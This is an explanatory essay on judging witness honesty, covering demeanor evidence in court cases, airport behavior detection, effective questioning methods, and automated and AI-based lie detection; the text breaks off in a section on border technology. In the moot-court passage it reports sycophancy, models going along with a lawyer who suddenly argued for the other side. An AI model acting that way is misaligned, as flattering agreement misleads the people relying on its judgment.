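In *N.S.*, the judge at a preliminary hearing ordered the complainant to remove her niqab before testifying. She had removed it for a driver's licence photo taken by a woman, and the judge concluded that her religious belief was "not that strong".

The seven Supreme Court of Canada judges who heard her appeal split three ways. Four of them, led by Chief Justice McLachlin, told trial judges to ask first whether the witness's belief is sincere and whether the veil would seriously endanger a fair trial. If so, the judge should look for an arrangement that protects both rights. If no arrangement would, the judge must weigh the benefits of removing the veil against the harm, which includes discouraging women who wear niqabs from reporting crimes. Two judges would have banned the niqab from criminal trials, partly because they saw a trial as communication with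 the public. Justice Abella, dissenting, would have let witnesses keep the niqab on unless the face itself mattered to the case, for example to establish identity.

The only scientific evidence in the record was an unpublished four-page review, which suggested that untrained people cannot accurately detect lies from faces. The majority did not think this was enough to reject the traditional view.

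Courts have made special arrangements to see a witness's face. Leggatt recounts a 2006 English family case in which a woman who said she had been forced into marriage agreed to unveil before a female judge. The only man present was her barrister, who hid behind an umbrella while she testified.

In *Less is more*, Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016) tested whether a veil makes lies harder to detect. They randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth while wearing a niqab, a hijab (a headscarf that leaves the face visible) or no veil. Observers then judged whether the women were lying. The first study used 232 observers in Canada, and the second used 291 in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. In both studies, observers were more accurate when the women wore either kind of veil. They did no better than guessing when the women were unveiled.

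It is unclear why a veil should help. Hiding the face cannot be the whole explanation, since the hijab leaves it visible. *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, a smaller study with 60 speakers and 90 observers, found that veils had no significant effect on accuracy, but observers relied more on what the women said when a niqab hid their faces.

In 2017, Vincent Denault and colleagues argued that the 2016 experiment's design did not accurately represent a court. They also objected to its methods and analysis, and considered it naive to change court practice because of it. The observers were indeed members of the public rather than judges, which is a good reason not to conclude that veils improve lie detection, but it does not show that veils impair it. Impairment would be surprising, because observers in other experiments did about as well with sound alone as with sound and picture.

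Leggatt points out that if seeing a face were essential, the law would have to bar blind people from serving as trial judges and jurors. In a Polish study he cites, blind participants were more accurate on average than sighted ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Behavior detection at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to read passengers' demeanor by watching for 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, and to send those who showed enough of them for extra screening. If more signs emerged, the officers called the police. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports, and the program had cost about $900 million since 2007. The US Government Accountability Office audited the program in *Aviation Security* (2013) and concluded that the available evidence did not support using such signs to identify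 dangerous passengers.

The Department of Homeland Security had compared the method with random selection at 43 airports. Officers chose 23,265 passengers by their behavior and 71,589 at random. The passengers chosen by behavior turned out to be "high-risk" more often, for example because they carried forged documents. But the officers knew why they had chosen each passenger, which could have influenced how they screened them, and the department had collected the data unevenly. GAO judged the comparison inconclusive.

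Officers also varied widely in how they applied the method. GAO examined the records of 2,199 officers at 49 airports and found that they referred between 0 and 26 passengers for every 160 hours worked. At least 76 officers took part in no referrals in two years. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could differ in how they interpreted certain behaviors.

In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list to 36 signs and offered 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of these sources provided valid evidence, which covered eight of the signs. Most of the others were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. GAO later reported that TSA ended the program in fiscal year 2017 and began moving the officers into ordinary screening.

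The airport officers' record shows that training thousands of people to read demeanor, with lives at stake, does not necessarily produce a demonstrable skill. It does not measure how well judges assess testimony, because the officers look for hostile intent among strangers and usually have little time with each one. TSA had to defend its method to auditors, but a judge who relies on demeanor faces no comparable check.

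### Who gets disbelieved

When people misread demeanor, the mistakes can fall mainly on particular groups. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar airport program in another country. Passengers whom officers selected for their behavior were more likely to face further questioning than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behavior with others of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the earlier result "was more the result of profiling".

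Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, measured the effect for autistic people. They left 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults in a room with an envelope containing $20. Nobody took the money, and everyone truthfully said so in a recorded interview. Each of 713 observers then watched one interview and rated how deceptive the speaker seemed, on a scale from 2 to 12. Autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher on average, and 28% of the observers mentioned averted eyes when explaining their ratings.

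Telling jurors to ignore averted eyes might not solve the problem. The two groups of speakers did not differ significantly in eye contact, repetitive movements or the three other behaviors the researchers recorded, and none of these explained the gap. Observers seem to have reacted to something else that is harder to identify. Telling them about autism worked better. When the researchers asked observers to rate the speaker again on the basis that he or she was autistic, the gap shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant.

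Context may matter too. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses just as credible as others, but the witnesses were describing a first-aid incident and had no obvious reason to lie. The risk of being wrongly disbelieved is probably greatest for someone already under suspicion. An explanation also has to come in time. In *McGraddie*, the son's lawyer tried to raise an autistic spectrum disorder only after the son had testified.

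Being seen can itself put autistic people at a disadvantage. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Logos, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of job interviews with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic candidates. Observers found non-autistic candidates more confident and better at communicating on video than in a transcript, but autistic candidates gained no such advantage from video.

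Traumatized witnesses face a different expectation, that a real victim will look distressed. Lim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people found rape complainants more credible if they showed distress, for example by crying, than if they smiled or showed little emotion. A woman left numb by trauma may therefore seem less credible.

Many asylum seekers have been through violence, and they often testify through an interpreter to an official from another culture. Leggatt said in *SS (Sri Lanka)*, a 2018 Court of Appeal judgment, that there is more reason to distrust demeanor when the witness is of a different nationality from the judge and uses an interpreter. He was reasoning from the circumstances, not from an experiment with asylum seekers, so the size of the effect is unknown. But his reasoning is sound, because the judge hears the witness's tone before knowing what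 the words mean, then hears the meaning in the interpreter's voice. A witness who lowers their eyes out of respect also risks looking dishonest, since people in most countries associate looking away with lying.

### The division among English judges

English judges disagree about how much weight to give a witness's demeanor. Lord Bingham's 1985 essay "The Judge as Juror" gave reasons to distrust demeanor, based on courtroom experience, and Leggatt found more than 50 judgments that refer to the essay. In *SS (Sri Lanka)*, Leggatt warned against giving demeanor significant weight and told judges to concentrate on what witnesses say and whether it fits the other evidence. By 2022, having read the psychological research, he had gone further, telling an audience that giving demeanor any weight in judging honesty is "not a rational approach to decision-making".

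The Court of Appeal had taken the conventional view a year earlier, in a family case called *B-M* (2021). It held that when documents from the time are unlikely to settle the facts, assessing credibility can "quite properly include the impression made upon the court by the witness". It added that the judge should allow for the pressures of giving evidence.

Two family court judgments, issued five days apart in July 2022, show how much can depend on a judge's approach to demeanor. In each case, the court had to decide whether the father had inflicted a baby's injuries. One judge, citing Bingham and *SS (Sri Lanka)*, reminded herself that it was unsafe to infer honesty from demeanor. The other, as Leggatt reads her judgment, gave substantial weight to her impression that the father was "honest" and "wholly believable".

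Statistically, Leggatt's conclusion is slightly too strong, because an impression that is right 54% of the time carries a little information. A judge who gave it only that much weight would be no less accurate for using it. But people don't weigh impressions that precisely. Leggatt reports that in Bond and DePaulo's 2008 analysis, whether a speaker had an honest demeanor affected observers' verdicts more than twice as much as whether the speaker was telling the truth.

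The approach in *B-M* has a different weakness: it relies on demeanor in the cases where documents are least likely to expose a mistake. A witness's manner is no more informative when documents are lacking, even though the judge then wants more evidence. The law already provides that when the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. In a case about an injured baby, though, that rule could return the child to the person who caused the injuries, so a family judge would understandably want to use every available impression.

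In Canada, the Ontario Court of Appeal has become more cautious about demeanor since *N.S.*, as Slaw describes. In *R. v. Rhayel*, it warned that culture, stereotypes and the pressures of a courtroom can affect demeanor, and found that the trial judge had relied too much on someone's demeanor in a videotaped statement. In *R. v. Hemsworth*, it criticized a judge for relying on a general idea of how an accused person should behave, without knowing how the accused in that case normally spoke. Neither ruling forbids judges to consider demeanor, so a judge who also gives other reasons can still be swayed by it.

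## What does expose lies, and does it take a human?

In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and to say how they found out. *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (Novotny, Carr and Frank, 2018) reports that only 2.4% had relied solely on the liar's words or behavior at the time. Most had learned the truth from physical evidence, other people or a confession, or because the story conflicted with something they already knew. The discovery often came hours, weeks or months after the lie.

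For *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021) had 25 students report lies as they detected them over ten weeks, because people may misremember how they caught an old lie. The students reported 67 lies, 41 of which came to light before they suspected anything. The liar's behavior accounted for only 17% of the clues that revealed those 41. When students suspected a lie, about a third of their methods for checking it involved the liar's behavior. But of the 19 methods they rated most useful, 14 involved seeking other information and only 4 relied on behavior. Four earlier studies combined found almost the same split between behavior and other clues, but one later study did not.

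This research covers only lies that people believe they have caught, so it cannot show how often outside evidence fails to expose a lie. A document is also more likely than a blush to convince someone that they have caught one.

Behavior matters more earlier, when people only suspect a lie. Novotny and colleagues asked some students about a lie they had discovered and others about one they had merely suspected. Behavior was the clue for 1% of the first group and 43% of the second. In a follow-up experiment, behavior made up 14% of the clues to discovered lies and 38% of the clues to suspected ones. Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, reanalyzed the data and found that behavior contributed more to suspicion than to discovery, but that even suspicion tended to come from other information.

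An uneasy look can mislead a judge even when it only prompts more questions. A judge who presses only witnesses who look uneasy will put the hard questions to nervous, honest people and spare calm liars.

### Comparing a story with what is known

A listener who knows the background can check whether a story fits it. Levine distinguishes this from reading cues. The number of details in an account is a cue, because anyone can count them. Judging content means working out what the details mean and whether they fit other known facts, which takes knowledge of the situation.

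Blair, Levine and Shaw tested this approach, which they called "content in context", in eight experiments published in 2010. Sánchez and colleagues report that observers were right 57% of the time with only the speaker's behavior to go on, and 75% when they also had useful background information.

A 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues suggests that watching a speaker's demeanor can make people worse at using better evidence. Observers who only watched the speakers were right 51% of the time. Those who knew only what incentive each speaker had to lie or tell the truth were right 97% of the time. Observers who had both were right 76% of the time. The 97% would not carry over to a trial, where honest and dishonest parties usually both want to win. But the drop to 76% suggests that a judge who has a reliable document may become less accurate by weighing the witness's manner against it.

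Levine advises investigating first and interviewing afterward. An interviewer who knows the facts can ask questions with checkable answers, and can revise a judgment of what is plausible as more facts emerge.

### Asking better questions

Simply talking with a speaker does little to expose lies, but the wording of the questions can matter a great deal.

The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes early results from Levine's trivia-game experiments. Interviewers asked the volunteers whether any cheating had occurred and then asked a follow-up question. When the follow-up was "Why should I believe you?", people who watched the interviews judged them correctly 50% of the time or less. When the interviewer asked what the volunteer's partner would say, accuracy rose to 70%. Honest volunteers looked guilty because they struggled to explain why anyone should believe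 them, but unlike the cheaters, they knew what their partners would say.

In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues then let experienced interrogators question volunteers from the same game. In most earlier studies, experts watched recordings. The few studies that let them ask questions either scripted the questions or barred them from seeking a confession, as Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014) explains.

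In the first experiment that Jarrett (2014) describes in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, the interviews lasted about four minutes. The interrogator asked volunteers how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might have cheated, and what their partner would say. The interrogator also threatened an investigation if the volunteers had cheated to sabotage the study, but said cheating for the money would not be so bad. In the second experiment, five US federal agents each used their own style.

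| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 33 | 89 |
| Interviews where cheating had occurred | 4 | 40 |
| Confessions | 4 | 34 |
| Interrogators' accuracy | 100% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of students who watched the recordings | 79.1% | 93.6% |

Most of the interrogators' accuracy came from confessions. In the second experiment, someone who judged those who confessed guilty and believed everyone else would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews (93%). The agents were right in 87, so their judgment of people who had not confessed gained them four more correct answers. Getting a guilty person to confess is a skill, but it is different from telling whether someone who sticks to a denial is lying.

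Nobody confessed falsely in the 78 interviews where no cheating had occurred, but 78 is too few to rule out a false confession rate of up to about 4%, and suspects in real cases may face much longer interrogations. An impartial judge also could not threaten a witness with an investigation while hinting that some motives would be forgivable. Adjudicators can more easily use the question about what the partner will say, because they can check the reply against the partner's answer.

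Active questioning has also worked outside the laboratory. Levine describes a randomized trial at international airports, published by Ormerod and Dando in 2014, in which security agents tried to detect mock passengers. Agents trained for two weeks to look for suspicious behavior caught 3% of them, while agents trained for the same time to question passengers about the content of their stories caught about two-thirds.

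### Holding back the evidence

Police can gain an advantage by choosing when to reveal what they know. Suppose a camera recorded a suspect entering a building. If the interviewer begins with the footage, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for the visit. But a guilty suspect who is first asked for a full account of the day may deny having been there, which the footage will contradict. In this method, which psychologists call the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer lets the suspect talk freely before gradually disclosing the evidence.

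In a typical experiment, some volunteers commit a mock crime while others do something similar but legal, and then everyone tries to convince an interviewer of their innocence. When interviewers disclosed the evidence late and gradually, guilty volunteers contradicted it more often. Two meta-analyses reviewed by Brennen and Magnussen (2022) in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* estimated the effect at 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations, both large by the standards of psychology. Social Science Space reports that withholding evidence in this way raised accuracy to 85%.

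Brennen and Magnussen consider this by far the most promising method that people can use, though few studies have tested it. They also warn that innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence, perhaps because they forgot a brief visit. A contradiction therefore justifies further investigation but does not prove guilt.

The method works only if the interviewer has independent evidence and the suspect does not know what it is. It therefore suits police interviews better than civil trials, where the parties usually exchange documents in advance. A judge can still benefit if the file includes an account that the witness gave before seeing the documents. Even without surprise, some witnesses, like the son's partner in *McGraddie*, abandon a story when they have to reconcile it with a document in public.

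### Making lies harder to tell

Another approach assumes that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so interviewers can make lies easier to detect by making the interview more demanding. They might ask for the story in a different order, ask unexpected questions, or encourage the speaker to say more. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of these techniques, 14 of which compared them directly with standard interviews. Accuracy was 71% with the techniques and 56% without them.

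The true advantage is probably smaller. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalyzed the same data. They objected that the original analysis mixed human judgments with statistical classification, and that it used unreliable data and comparison groups with unusual results. Brennen and Magnussen cite a later meta-analysis in which observers correctly classified 62% of truth-tellers and 50% of liars, or 56% overall if there are equal numbers of each. Vrij and colleagues found the same accuracy for standard interviews. Observers with training reached 75% in the best-controlled studies, but the research showed signs that favorable results were more likely to be published. Even the original 71% is no better than the 74% that Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception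 detection*, found for software that scores finished statements.

Training people to watch for cues achieves even less. Levine cites a meta-analysis in which training raised accuracy from 54% to 58%. Trained observers caught more lies (55%, up from 49%) but recognized slightly fewer truths (56%, down from 58%), so they had mainly become more suspicious. In one experiment, untrained observers scored 50%, those taught cues that distinguished lies from truths in the test scored 58%, and those taught useless cues scored 56%, which suggests that most of the gain came from paying closer attention.

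Examiners trained in what to listen for still make many errors. In Criterion-Based Content Analysis, which courts in some countries admit as evidence, they look for features thought to mark real memories, such as unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. According to Brennen and Magnussen, a threshold that caught 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements, and one that rejected only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

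### An alibi and a receipt

Suppose a witness says she was eating alone in a café across town when someone damaged a shop. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance she is lying.

The judge might first consider her demeanor. If the judge is as accurate as the average observer in Bond and DePaulo's review, deciding that she looks dishonest should raise the suspicion only slightly, from 30% to 34%, and deciding that she looks honest should lower it only to 27%.

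The judge might instead ask what she ordered, when, and how she paid. She says she bought soup at about seven and paid by card. The café's records can confirm or contradict her. Suppose an honest witness's purchase would appear in the records 90% of the time, and a liar's invented purchase would match a real one 5% of the time, perhaps because a friend had used her card. A matching receipt would reduce the suspicion from 30% to about 2%, and finding no match would raise it to 80%.

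These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how good the records are. If the café kept only half its receipts, a missing receipt would raise the suspicion to just 45%. The witness might also be honest but thinking of the wrong evening, so the judge should look for a receipt from the day before too.

The order of questions and evidence matters too. If a lawyer shows the witness the receipt before asking what she ordered, a liar whose friend used the card can say "soup". If the lawyer asks first, the liar has to guess. She could avoid guessing by saying she was at home alone, which nobody can check. Brennen and Magnussen report that liars tend to offer fewer checkable details than truth-tellers. But many honest people really were at home alone, and better questioning can't produce evidence that they were.

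### What cross-examination is known to do

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". It lets the opposing side confront a witness with documents, earlier statements and gaps in the story. A lawyer who knows the case well can use it to combine several of the methods that work in experiments.

It is only an assumption that cross-examination generally exposes lies more often than it casts doubt on truthful testimony. The experiments described above tested interviewers who wanted to find out what had happened, whereas a cross-examiner wants to win and may be questioning a truthful witness. Cross-examiners also rely on leading questions, which suggest their own answer, while Levine recommends open-ended questions and building rapport. He also found that a hostile question, "Why should I believe you?",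 can make honest people look guilty. Without ground truth, nobody knows how often this happens in real trials.

A judge or juror can guard against this by asking whether a cross-examination produced new evidence, such as the witness admitting she was in the building, or only more demeanor, such as her becoming flustered.

### Can an AI model ask the questions?

These methods require an interviewer to know the file, notice what an answer leaves open, and think of a question that an honest person could answer more easily than a liar. None of them depends on reading faces. Much of the skill is evidently in getting informative answers rather than interpreting them, because students who watched the experts' recordings also scored far above the usual 54%. The interviewer's work is all with language and facts, and AI models might be able to do it.

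Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether models can ask the questions a judge would ask. They used transcripts from 62 cases argued before the US Supreme Court in 2024. Each system received the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and had to produce what a particular justice would say next. Human raters compared the responses with one another and with what the justices actually said, and chose the more realistic. Four of the eight systems scored higher than the real justices. Real justices also make routine procedural remarks, which raters may have found less convincing, so the scores don't show that the systems are better judges.

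Given repeated attempts, five of the eight systems raised some aspect of more than 60% of the legal issues that came up in the real arguments, although the best covered only 41% of the issues in full. When the researchers planted errors in a lawyer's argument, the best systems challenged more than 80% of the examples for seven of the ten types of error. They had more trouble with misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. Letting a system search the case documents helped it catch false statements about the law. A questioner has a similar task when a witness's answer conflicts with the file.

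The systems did worst in a test where the lawyer suddenly conceded the case and began arguing for the other side. They challenged this less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the person it is talking to. A model that doesn't challenge such an obvious reversal would be of little use for questioning a witness who lies.

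Newer models have since surpassed those the researchers used, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the failure rates may now be lower. The test also involved lawyers debating points of law, not witnesses describing events. It shows that models can produce many of the questions a judge would ask, but not that they can expose a lying witness. A direct test would repeat Levine's trivia game with a model as the interviewer and count how many cheaters it caught and how many honest players it accused. Cheaters might confess less readily to a machine, or more readily if they felt less ashamed.

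### The power to get an answer

Asking a good question achieves little if nobody has to answer it. In the café example, the judge needs the café's records as well as the witness's account. The owner may refuse to give those records to a stranger, but a court can order the owner to produce them, summon the friend who might have used the card, and penalize people who disobey. An AI model that thinks of the same questions has none of these powers.

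Judges can compel evidence because the law gives their office that power, not because of their ability. A private citizen with the same skill could not do so. A legislature could let a court official issue orders that a model proposed, or give legal force to the orders of an automated tribunal. There may be good reasons not to, since an order can invade someone's privacy and disobeying it can lead to imprisonment, but those reasons concern who should hold power over people rather than who is better at catching lies.

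Human adjudicators do not always have this power either. A criminal defendant can usually refuse to testify, and an official who decides claims on paper, however skilled at questioning, may have no practical way to question anyone. A model that could ask the claimant follow-up questions and request missing records would have a better chance of discovering a lie.

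## Do machines detect lies better than people?

An AI model that questioned a claimant would still have to judge whether the answers were true. Researchers have tried training software on written statements labeled true or false, asking general-purpose models such as Gemini or Claude for a verdict, and training systems on video, which includes the speaker's face and voice. Software trained on written statements has the longest and best record, and it ignores demeanor.

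### From labeled examples to a verdict

Suppose an insurer wants to sort honest accounts of burglaries from invented ones. It first collects accounts and labels each one true or false. A program then turns each account into numbers. The simplest programs count features such as names, times and pronouns, while newer ones use embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A learning algorithm looks for a rule that separates the true accounts from the false ones, for example by giving each count a weight, much as Hartwig and Bond's equations did. The software then applies the rule to a new account, usually producing a score between 0 and 1, and labels the account a lie if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5.

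The software learns how the accounts labeled false differ from the others, whatever the reason, without checking whether a burglary happened. If most of the liars in the collection typed on their phones and so wrote shorter sentences, a rule that treats short sentences as a sign of lying would score well. Researchers normally test the software on accounts they left out of the training, which exposes rules that fit only chance patterns. This rule would pass that test because most of the liars in those accounts typed on their phones too. Researchers would need accounts collected elsewhere to expose it.

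Loconte and colleagues found that 74 of the 289 reports they reviewed used the same collections of hotel reviews, the most reused data in the field. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so software can score well by telling the two groups of writers apart, even if it can't detect lies.

### What 25 years of text classifiers achieved

In October 2026, Loconte and colleagues published a review of 289 reports describing 6,136 trained models. They could pool results for 3,653 of the models, which averaged 74.4% accuracy, plus or minus about three percentage points, assuming half the statements are lies. Unaided people score about 54%.

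Most of the advantage seems to come from combining many verbal cues. An earlier meta-analysis of software that relied on single cues, such as how often a speaker used a type of word, found about 55% accuracy. Counting only checkable details gives about 60%.

More advanced software has helped little. Embeddings improved accuracy by 1.5 points over simple counts. Smaller language models trained further on labeled statements were 3.5 points more accurate than traditional statistical methods, but large language models were 1.2 points less accurate. Researchers mostly asked the large models for a verdict without training them for the task, which may explain the difference. The result for large models comes from only 12 reports, and the search for studies ended with 2025, so it does not cover the strongest current models.

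Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because methods with little in common reach that range. People trained to score the content of statements by hand reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying harder reach 71%, though Levine and others dispute the second figure. It isn't clear whether the ceiling reflects how little the words reveal or how poor the data are. If complex software adds so little accuracy, a court would have good reason to prefer a simple model, because a losing party can examine how it reached its result.

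### Why 74% in a study is not 74% in a courtroom

Very little of this research resembles testimony. About 42% of the reports concerned fake reviews, and 64% studied outright fabrication, whereas a witness may give a mostly true account and change one detail. The setting also matters, and a hearing is more like an in-person experiment than an online one. After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 80.5% for online experiments and 62% for in-person ones. The in-person estimate is very uncertain (45% to 76%), and online studies may do better partly because they supply more training data.

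The labels are often doubtful too. Only 36 reports, about 12%, used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, such as descriptions of a video they had shown to the speaker. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or be honest and relied on them to comply. About a quarter inferred who was lying from other evidence, which in some cases was the impression of human raters. Software trained on such impressions learns what people find suspicious, whether or not it is related to lying.

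Accuracy also falls when the statements come from an unfamiliar source. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset, where accuracy was an average of 4.7 points lower. Some results were much worse. Software that could recognize false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about intentions, and cues that worked in one language failed in another. A court that bought a classifier trained on insurance claims would therefore have to test it again on asylum interviews, but it would seldom have reliable labels showing which statements were false. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judges also often accept lies that a language model has rewritten.

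Even a classifier that kept its 74% accuracy in court would wrongly accuse many people. Suppose it is equally accurate on lies and truths, and 200 of 1,000 witnesses are lying. It would flag 148 of the liars and 208 of the 800 honest witnesses, so only 42% of the people it flagged would be lying. That is still much better than the average observer, who would be right about only 23% of the people they judged to be lying.

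Classifiers also adapt poorly to a lopsided mix of lies and truths. When nine in ten statements in a dataset belonged to the same category, the expected accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% that would come from giving every statement the more common label.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Few adjudicators have thousands of labeled statements to train a classifier on. It is easier to give a general-purpose model a recording and ask whether the speaker is lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) did this in 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a long-superseded Google model. They varied the subject, the length of the recording, the share of liars, and whether the model received video or only sound. Telling the model to answer as different people, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference to its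 accuracy.

The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends. It judged 71.7% of those statements true, a stronger truth bias than people usually have. The bias reversed with interviews about cheating, where the model labeled more than three-quarters of the speakers as cheaters who were lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university, reports that in one study the model judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths.

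The model correctly identified 86% of liars, but it also called 80.5% of honest speakers liars. If one witness in five were lying, the model's accusation would raise the probability that a witness was lying only from 20% to 21%. A bias like this causes the most errors where most people are honest. On interviews that people judge with more than 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

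Earlier experiments with written statements had found the opposite bias, toward belief. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgments. People judged 59% to 64% of the statements true, and the models judged 67% to 99% true, depending on the prompt. Even with a prompt meant to arouse suspicion, the models judged almost every statement true. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found less truth bias in models that reason at length before answering, but still more than in people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, identified truths well but lies poorly.

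The difference between written and recorded statements does not seem to explain the reversal, because models also labelled most opinions about friends truthful when the opinions were on video. The subject of the statement seems to matter more. A court that tested a model on one type of case could therefore find that it labelled too many people truthful, then discover that it labelled nearly everyone a liar in another type.

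In an August study, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether models detect lies better when given more information about lying. They used 700 written statements from five datasets, half or nearly half of them lies. They gave each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a summary of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, a search program also supplied six passages from the theory's main publications. Levine, who devised one of the theories, took no part in building the systems or calculating the results.

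Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them, almost exactly the human average. The choice of theory changed accuracy only slightly, from 51% to 59%, but it greatly changed how many statements the models classified as truthful. The share was 32% under the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, and 88% under Levine's truth-default theory. An official who had a model consult the research before deciding might get a more learned explanation, but the choice of theory would mostly determine how readily the model classified statements as lies.

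### Systems that read faces and voices

Other systems analyze video directly, combining features such as facial movements, gaze and vocal pitch to reach a verdict. Several recent ones also generate a written explanation. Two teams with overlapping members tested their systems on the same three datasets. One contains clips of contestants telling true or false stories on a British comedy game show. In the other two, volunteers in a laboratory describe pictures, or say what they think of people they like or dislike.

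*DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also tested general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the other trained system. The table gives the percentage of clips that each system classified correctly.

| System | Game show | Pictures | Opinions of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special training | 59.5% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
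| Gemini 3 Pro, no special training | 62.1% | 53.4% | 51.9% |
| DeceptionX, trained on clips from the same dataset | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.6% |
| DeceptionX, trained only on the other two datasets | 58.4% | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| DecepGPT, trained on clips from the same dataset | 73.2% | 63.5% | 61.3% |
| DecepGPT, trained only on the other two datasets | 63.5% | 59.6% | 57.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly beat chance only on the game show, where contestants are performing for an audience. Google has since released a newer model, so current models may do better. Scores may also depend on how researchers prompt the models. Huang and colleagues measured 66.4% for GPT-4o on the game show, seven points higher than its score in the table, although they gave it only the picture.

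Training helped, but much of the gain disappeared on clips from an unfamiliar dataset. A courtroom would also be unfamiliar, because witnesses answer a lawyer's questions for hours, while the game-show clips last 2 to 19 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are lying. Their system was right 62.6% of the time on average when they trained and tested it on the same country's show, and 57.7% when they tested it on another country's. A program that called every contestant a liar would do better, at about 67%, but the researchers present their results as evidence that the system transfers well between cultures.

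The best evidence for video systems comes from *ThinkDeception* (2026), which trained a system on two datasets and tested it on two others. The system scored 71.2% on clips from real trials and 69.4% on Box of Lies, a game from an American talk show. Three older kinds of trained system scored about 60% on the trial clips and between 48% and 59% on the game.

If other teams can reproduce these results, they will be the first strong sign that such a system can work outside the setting it was trained for. But the full trial dataset has only 121 clips, so chance could move the score by eight points either way, and the labels depend partly on verdicts that may be wrong. In Box of Lies, 862 of the 1,049 statements are lies. If the researchers used every statement, a program that always answered "lie" would have scored 82%.

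General-purpose models have produced very different results on the same dataset of trial clips. *ThinkDeception* reports 39.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study in which models such as GPT-4o reached nearly 80%. A model could score well on this dataset without detecting lies, because the clips include famous cases, such as the murder trial of Jodi Arias, whose verdicts may appear in its training data.

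*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2026 contest in which eighteen teams built systems to detect lies in footage from outside their training data. The results are a partly independent check, because the organizers reran the entrants' software themselves. The winner scored 71.4%, using a program that turned facial movements and expressions into written descriptions for a language model to analyze. The next two teams scored about 57%. They also did extremely badly on a measure that drops when a system rarely identifies one of the two categories, which suggests that they gave nearly every clip the same label. The winning score is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the technology in general because the gap between first and second place was so large.

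None of these results isolates demeanor, because most of the systems receive audio as well as video, and the audio includes the speaker's words. *ThinkDeception* argues that conflicts between face and voice reveal lies better than the logic of what the speaker says. It bases this on an experiment that removed different rewards from the system's training. The experiment shows which rewards helped the system learn, but not how well it would detect lies without the speaker's words.

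Another problem is that a system's written explanation can describe the video accurately and still give a bad reason for the verdict. In one example from *ThinkDeception*, the system labels a speaker deceptive and cites a fake smile, a trembling voice and frequent looking away. A judge might find this persuasive because it resembles what people already believe about liars. But in the research that DePaulo and colleagues reviewed, liars and truth-tellers hardly differed in eye contact or smiling.

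### Automated lie detection at borders

Governments have tried similar technology on travelers. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. An animated border guard asked travelers questions while software analyzed their faces through a webcam. In the United States, border officials tested AVATAR, a kiosk that interviewed travelers and monitored signals such as their voices and eyes.

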